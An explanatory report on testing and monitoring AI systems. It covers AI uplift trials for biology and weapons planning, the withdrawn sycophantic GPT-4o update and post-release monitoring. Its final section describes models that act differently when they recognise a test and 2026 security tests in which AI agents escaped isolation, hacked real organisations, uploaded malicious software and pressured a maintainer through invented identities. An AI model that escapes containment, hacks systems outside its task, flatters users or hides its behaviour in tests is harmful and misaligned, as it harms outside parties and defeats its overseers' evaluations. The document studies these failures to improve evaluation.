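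### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. If this was the main obstacle, better models might not help much. But a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND pointed to another cause. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks of participants who had used the models.

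They looked closely at how people chose the materials for one of the tasks, a step that could be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the bench work. But the 56 included people who had requested several wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt and four more used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

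Much of the failure therefore came before manual skill mattered, in work that should suit a language model. The 41% may be too high an estimate for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. The analysis covers only the group with models, so it does not change the estimate of uplift.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They suggest that future trials could find more uplift. This is plausible, but the evidence is again about the model's answers, and the medical trial showed that people can fail to benefit from a model that answers correctly.

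### Large gains on a screen

Models of the same generation made a much bigger difference when the task was to produce a written answer or computer code. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

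The novices gained a great deal from using the models, yet the models alone often did better than the novices did with them. A large uplift can therefore leave a large gap between what a model can do and what its users achieve with it.

The estimate comes from few people. Ten participants did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without the models. The other 47 typically did one coding task each. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this comparison is weak evidence of who would do better with equal time and tools.

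*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses these findings alongside the laboratory trial, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials that recruit only novices would not detect this difference. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior experience changed the effect in cell culture and found no sign that it did, but nearly all their participants had very little experience.

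### An uplift study before release

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a group led by a team at Amazon, used an uplift study to help decide how to release a newer model. Their paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describes the model only as a frontier model that was not yet public. They collected written attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from 527 non-experts, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

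One group planned with only a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group never used the model, and a third had it from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Comparing the groups separates the model's effect on writing a plan from its effect on improving one. In at least one field, the model helped with one of these tasks and hurt the other.

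The researchers decided beforehand that a difference would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. By this standard, the model provided material uplift for radiological threats but not for the other three. After changes to its training and content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

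The quality of the model's output was a poor guide to uplift here too. Experts judged its instruction to be at expert level in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift, so a company that tested only the output would have missed this difference.

But the 10% rule can hide changes that matter. For biological plans made with the model, the experts' average estimate of the chance of successfully delivering a weapon was about 7%. If the chance without the model had been 3.5%, the model would have doubled it, yet the rise would have been far below the ten-point minimum. Whether a doubling is acceptable depends on how bad the outcome would be, and a fixed minimum doesn't account for that.

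### Trials that take longer than the models last

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A benchmark can be rerun on a new model within hours, but a trial needs new participants. Users also change. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected complete beginners to gain little from AI at first, and perhaps much more after six months of practice. Another found that, after an update midway through the team's preparations, a model had started to refuse requests it used to accept.

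Most trials are also small. The 16 studies that came up in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Participants often differ from the people they stand in for, in motive as much as in skill. A student paid by the hour may give up sooner than a determined attacker. Someone judging an invented illness feels no pain or fear, and it's hard to say whether a real patient would question the chatbot more or less carefully.

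RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) sets out practices for four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. They are meant to help researchers establish that access to AI caused a difference, judge where else the result applies, and let others repeat the work. The interviews, by a team led from RAND, produced more specific proposals:

- Organisations could share a library of tasks and agree on standard control groups, so that results from different studies are comparable.
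- Researchers could measure how skilled participants are with AI, then train them or take the differences into account.
- Developers could keep a model version fixed and available until a study ends.
- Control groups could use restricted laptops, with an amnesty afterwards in which people can admit to having used AI.

The laboratory trial did several of these things, but its models changed partway through. A larger pilot, which Hong and colleagues recommend for future studies, might have helped most, because a realistic estimate of the success rate would have shown that 153 people were too few. AI agents can replace participants in early pilots to expose badly designed tasks. Paskov and colleagues caution that agents may not behave like people, so good results with simulated users would be weak evidence about real ones.

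Reporting is another weakness. One interviewee complained that developers often do not report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complex. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

Staged releases, which many companies already use, are a cheaper source of evidence. If a company gives a new system to some customers before others, for reasons unrelated to their ability or motivation, researchers can compare the two groups. The participants are real users doing their own work with the current model. This method suits ordinary uses such as medical advice much better than weapons research, where the aim is to find the danger before anyone outside the company has access.

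## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025, and monitoring after release

A trial with real users can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users, and they liked it. The company then released the update to everyone, but withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

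Besides complimenting people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a brief explanation from the week of the withdrawal. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found this explanation "relatively thin", but likened OpenAI's later, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem after an outage.

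### The training behind the update

OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

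The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the combined model, so it could have found the problem before release if one of its checks had covered sycophancy.

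### What each check measured

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus answers on suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some found it slightly "off" |
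| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

The safety result comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI also tests for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, and uses red teams, but it runs these checks mainly on its most advanced models.

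A sycophantic model can still solve equations and write working code, so its good offline results are not surprising. The safety evaluations mostly focused on users who want to do harm, but sycophancy can hurt someone who only wanted encouragement.

The A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product, was the most realistic check but also the most misleading. Users rate an answer soon after reading it, so someone may click thumbs-up when ChatGPT praises their weak business plan and only discover the problem months later. OpenAI had also trained the update on such ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would be likely to do well in the test.

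The usage figures had a similar weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people who received the update were more likely to come back daily. But in a month-long study that OpenAI had run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the previous autumn, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but a rise in daily use is still poor evidence that a new version is good for people.

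### Why the testers' doubts did not stop the release

The two accounts of the spot checks differ on whether the testers identified sycophancy by name. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag it and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

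In either case, OpenAI had to weigh testers' impressions against several sets of good results. It launched because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Its rules also favoured a launch. A failed safety evaluation could block a release, but OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it had no formal way to block a release because a tester was uneasy.

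OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although the company's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work had not yet reached the people approving releases. The AI company Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Even a crude test might have helped, such as showing a model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and comparing the verdicts.

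### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when its only evidence was rough measures or testers' impressions. It said it would give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to explain the known limitations of minor updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

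By August 2025, OpenAI had a measure of sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests with real users, the share of answers that were sycophantic fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The fixed-prompt test therefore predicted the size of the improvement fairly well.

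The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced the later measurements, the model may have learned to avoid whatever the method detects while remaining sycophantic in other ways. A check by people who did not help design the score would help show whether this happened.

### Six things to monitor

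OpenAI discovered the April fault by watching what happened after release. In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organisations do this and what makes it difficult. The study draws on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, shown here with examples from a hypothetical hospital chatbot.

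| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether it recognises urgent symptoms as often after a model update as before |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response times and outages on a busy Monday morning |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its answers good? | How often it agrees with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis |
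| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another patient's records |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether it keeps conversations longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people across a region start to put off seeing a doctor |

Sycophancy falls mainly under human factors, and a workshop participant asked how anyone could monitor it. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That is plausible, but the proportions also depend on who attended and which papers NIST selected. The study records what practitioners find difficult and does not measure how often monitoring fails.

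### What gets in the way

Practitioners told NIST that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure, which tools to trust and what to do when they found something odd. Suppose the hospital's chatbot misses 4% of urgent cases in May and 5% in June. Unless the hospital has already set a threshold, its staff will have to decide on the spot whether to switch it off. They may not have these figures, because finding out which cases were urgent means following up patients, which can be slow, expensive or impossible.

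Which measures are useful also depends on what a system is for. An airport needs to know what proportion of legitimate questions its chatbot refuses, but a hospital also needs to know about missed emergencies. One workshop participant complained that every use had its own way of calculating metrics, which made it hard to build common monitoring software.

Another obstacle is that neither the hospital nor the developer has all the information, and trade secrets, privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent them from sharing what they know. OpenAI both developed GPT-4o and ran ChatGPT, so in April 2025 it could connect complaints with a change to the model and reverse the change itself. A hospital would have had to persuade its supplier to reverse it.

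Monitoring also costs money, especially when people have to review conversations or follow users for months. Cheaper methods can give misleading results. Participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys, so the answers would come mainly from unhappy users. A company may struggle to recover the cost if its customers won't pay for monitoring and its competitors don't do any.

Privacy is the remaining obstacle. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a bad answer would often do the most damage in these conversations.

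### Analysing conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use its Claude models without staff having to read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
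3. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. Another check removes any description that still contains private information, and the software arranges the rest into broader topics for analysts to explore.

In a test, Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

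Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show. In one case, it found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but further investigation showed that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam. Anthropic banned them. It also used Clio in October 2024 to look for unexpected problems after releasing a model that could operate a computer.

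Anthropic also used Clio to check its automatic safety filters. The analysis showed that the filters wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Pre-release tests might not have included any of these cases.

Clio discards small clusters, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot establish what a user intended or what they did after the conversation ended. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that stronger privacy protection means less detail. Clio is much less private in safety investigations than in research, because for investigations Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

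Clio might not have revealed the sycophancy in GPT-4o either. If it grouped conversations by topic, flattering answers about business plans would have been in the same cluster as honest ones. An analyst would have had to ask a specific question, such as whether the assistant ever disagreed with the user.

The wording of such questions matters. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and that the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. But those chats were more casual than typical Claude conversations, and some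 questions that had worked on them failed on the Claude data.

Questions about problems are especially risky. If researchers ask a model what went wrong in each conversation and do not allow the answer "nothing", it will find a fault every time. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such results overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong.

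Anthropic and outside researchers disagree about how well the system protects privacy. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published results, and the team could not. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could use invented conversations to extract private medical details from a local copy of the system in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical against the real system. Annamalai and colleagues think an audit should assume a stronger attacker, and they doubt that anything less than a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy will be enough.

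### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a total of 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added.

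Unlike counts of incidents, these estimates are rates, but they do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been distressed anyway, and some may have received good advice. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress in early 2025, so there is no earlier rate for judging whether the April update made matters worse.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose software flags 0.12% of users and catches 80% of those who show signs of psychosis or mania. If it wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users, the true rate is about 0.09%, or 700,000 people. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the true rate is about 0.025%, or 200,000 people. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

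OpenAI also measured how ChatGPT responded to these users before and after an update to GPT-5. It reported both test results from more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject and an estimate from real use. In the table, a failure is an answer that did not fully meet OpenAI's standards.

| Subject | Failures in the test, before and after | Reduction in the test | Reduction in real use |
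|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The test correctly predicted an improvement in all three areas but overstated it in two. The comparison is rough. OpenAI chose the test conversations because earlier models handled them badly, and the real-use figure for self-harm also reflects other new safeguards. Clinicians judging whether answers were acceptable agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Still, other developers could publish the same pair of figures for their own updates, which would be one of the most informative ways to check whether a test predicts real behaviour.

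OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use.

### Whether users become the test subjects

One objection to relying on monitoring is that it turns customers into test subjects. People in a drug trial consent to take part, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and doctors can exclude anyone at particular risk. ChatGPT's users had none of these protections in April 2025, and many would not have known that the model had changed, since OpenAI had not announced the update.

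Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She had tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

OpenAI replies that it cannot predict every problem, and that real use helps reveal subtle ones such as a change in tone. The estimates of distress support this. Suppose an update doubled the proportion of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%. In a trial with 10,000 people on each version, the expected numbers would be 7 and 14, a difference that could well be due to chance. With 100,000 people on each version, they would be 70 and 140, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance, but a laboratory study is unlikely to recruit that many people.

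This is a good argument for monitoring but a weak defence of the April release, because OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong beforehand and a test for sycophancy was feasible. A company must have tested for known harms before it can reasonably say that it needs real use to find rare or unexpected ones.

The objection is also better aimed at releasing a system too early than at monitoring it. If a company releases a product without monitoring it, users run the same risks and nobody learns from the results. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be used to calculate a rate and don't prove that ChatGPT caused each crisis, but they are the kind of harm OpenAI was not looking for at the time.

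Asking for volunteers, as OpenAI proposed, would solve much of the problem of consent, but people who sign up to try new AI models may be more confident and better informed than average. A trial of such people could easily miss the effects on someone who is isolated or prone to delusions. A volunteer trial is therefore a useful first stage, but everyone else would still need to be monitored.

### Staged release and rollback

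OpenAI released the April 2025 update in stages, but this did little good. The small trial measured whether users liked the model, so it could not expose a fault that users liked. OpenAI then began the full release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, which left little time for complaints to build up while most people still had the old version.

To set a stopping rule in advance, a company needs a baseline from the old version, a limit on how much worse the new one may be, and enough users and time at each stage to detect the difference. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for such thresholds. A stage might have to last months to detect a slow effect such as emotional reliance, and few companies would wait that long to release an improvement in coding or maths.

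By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This was quick, but OpenAI later noted that such changes affect a model's behaviour less than further training does. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

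A rollback can restore a version with the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to an update from late March that was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, it had no routine way to compare the older versions and choose the least sycophantic one.

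Commercial pressure can also undo a correction. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The April update had done well on measures that included daily use.

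Neither safeguard helps someone who has already acted on bad advice. Rollback is also impossible for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have or see how people use them.

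## When a model misjudges whether it is being tested: evaluation awareness and the cyber tests of 2026

None of OpenAI's formal checks on the April 2025 update covered sycophancy. Even a test that covers the right subject can mislead if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The model may then behave better than it would in real use, which makes the result too favourable. In 2026 several organisations had the opposite problem, when models in security tests treated real computer systems as part of the exercise and broke into them.

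### Models that recognise a test

During Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model told a simulated user that it thought the conversation was a test and that it would prefer the user to be honest about it. Fortune (2025) reports that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange.

That figure counts only cases where the model stated its suspicion. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a neural network. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* explains that certain internal patterns, which seemed to represent how artificial the scenario was, became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these patterns,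 the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests and saw its behaviour change. Recognising tests had improved some of Sonnet 4.5's results, though it did not explain all of the model's good behaviour. Suppressing internal activity can have side effects, so the rise in misbehaviour is only a rough guide to how the model would behave in real use.

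Anthropic's usual tests included three groups of extreme scenarios in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. According to a passage from the system card that Willison quotes, Anthropic did not publish the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests. The scenarios were so alike that the company expected the model to recognise them even when it made no remark.

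In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model voices suspicion that it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

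### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of situations that it takes to be real and a share *q* of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the test scenarios, the test will measure

(1 − *r*) × *p* + *r* × *q*.

If *p* is 5%, *q* is zero and the model recognises 40% of the scenarios as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 3%. If the next version recognises 80%, the measured rate is 1%. The developer would announce that misbehaviour had fallen by two thirds, although nothing had changed for users. Running more scenarios would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to the true 5%.

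To correct the result, an evaluator would need to know how often the model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour. Discarding the transcripts in which the model mentions a test isn't enough, because it may have recognised others without saying so. Unlike unrepresentative test questions, this threat to external validity may also get worse as models improve.

### Tests built from real conversations

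Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5's remarks an "urgent sign that our evaluation scenarios need to be made more realistic". One way to make them more realistic is to use real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a method for doing this called *Deployment Simulation*. A developer takes earlier conversations between users and a released model, processes them to protect privacy, and has a new model write the next reply. The proportion of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. The developer can later compare the forecast with the real rate.

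The researchers made this comparison for GPT-5.4. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was right about the direction of the change 92% of the time. Estimates from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The forecasts were also closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 comparisons, and closer than the estimates from the difficult prompts in all four. Those counts are small enough that chance could explain them.

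The new model classified replayed and real conversations as tests at about the same rate, but its rate for traditional tests was different. OpenAI also argues that the replayed prompts are representative of recent use, and that a developer can cover more kinds of behaviour just by replaying more conversations.

Few other tests come with evidence that they predict what happens after release. But the method predicts how often a model gives a bad reply, not how many people those replies harm. The conversations also contain the old model's answers, and users may say different things to the new model or use it for new purposes. Rare failures are as hard to find as in any other test of the same size.

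The conversations are also hard for outsiders to access, because they belong to the companies that run chatbots. OpenAI itself says governments and independent researchers need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions.

Ordinary conversations are also less useful for testing dangerous abilities such as hacking, because most users never ask the model to use them. Developers instead build artificial exercises and may tell the model it is in a simulation.

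### Security tests that reached real systems

Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must retrieve secret information from a computer set up for the purpose. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. They usually switch off existing safeguards for the tests, because they would learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refused to hack. In the summer of 2026, four developers and a government institute acknowledged that models in such tests had acted against real organisations.

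OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of an isolated environment in July and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI was testing several models, including a research model it never intended to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, in search of solutions to the tasks. Agents that should have worked separately had found a way to exchange messages. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how serious it was.

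In their written reasoning, these agents described Hugging Face as an outside company and the intrusion as arguably unauthorised, so they did not mistake it for a simulation. But they did misjudge the test. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted. Some had read about the benchmark online and concluded that they also had to pass a second check, which OpenAI's version did not include. Much of their later activity therefore could not have improved their scores.

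Anthropic's four cases all involved exercises from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The first three cases appear in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records.
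- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The previous January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so, and the model then entered an outside organisation's system.

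The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and to let them download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using invented identities to pressure the person responsible for approving changes. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

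The Meta and Google cases also involved Irregular. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular for giving the model internet access, according to a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a source saying that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

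| Tester | Containment | How the tester found out | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models exploited unknown flaws in a service for installing software | Its own security alert on 19 July | Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular's exercises had internet access by mistake | A review of old tests from 23 July, with a fourth case found in August | Irregular and the affected organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July and in September |
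| AISI | Deliberate internet access, with no live monitoring designed for the test | Its own security alert on 28 July | GitHub, the site hosting the software project, and other affected parties, then the public on 4 August |
| Meta | The same mistake at Irregular | Irregular says it notified developers in late July | The public in early August |
| Google | The same mistake at Irregular | Irregular says it notified developers in late July | The three companies, and the public on 18 September |

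Some cases might have stayed hidden if OpenAI had not published its own case. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 old test runs, and Anthropic then told Irregular. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions. The search missed some records, including those of the January case. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

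The first three Anthropic cases came from six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who ran 3,000 such tests would have an 88% chance of seeing no intrusion. In AISI's test, unauthorised actions occurred in ten runs, or about one in 12. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs in which AISI used Mythos 5. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000 because they cover different models, tasks and conditions, so another tester cannot use either to predict its own results. AISI's runs were also not independent of one another, since some agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind.

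### What the testers changed

OpenAI stopped using the research model, delayed some training and isolated its test environments more strictly. Software now has to monitor the agents' written reasoning in every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff should pause the activity after any of the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

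Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and set rules for resuming them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these rules, test environments should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before each evaluation. Evaluators should also check that every task has a solution, state which systems are off limits and monitor the test as it runs. Anthropic also built software that can block an attempt to leave the test environment before it succeeds.

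AISI will now require a specific reason for internet access and is adding live monitoring. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

### An honest mistake or biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered its cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, and in its written reasoning it often described the systems it found as simulated. In September, Anthropic revised this view, saying it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude wrote.

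The more innocent explanation is somewhat plausible, because much of a model's training takes place in simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards assuming they are in one. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 exercises are simulated. If a model sees a sign that is 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, the odds are still about ten to one that the exercise is simulated. But a second, independent sign of the same strength would make the odds about ten to one that the internet is real, and Mythos 5 saw many such signs.

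Anthropic tested whether the model could interpret these signs. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses from outside systems one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to be probably real. In the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning at only about 1% of steps. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it rarely did so while pursuing the task.

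Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the software, and changed the evidence it saw. With stronger signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. It abandoned the original route every time only when it was explicitly told that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

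Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real had almost no effect. When Anthropic added a notice prohibiting access, the model interacted with the company's system in 23% of reruns, down from 69%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced this to zero. A test that checks only whether a model can tell a real system from a simulated one would have missed this mistake.

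The reruns also undermined the most encouraging result from July, that the newest of the three models had stopped without being told to. When Anthropic restarted that model at the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original run had been lucky.

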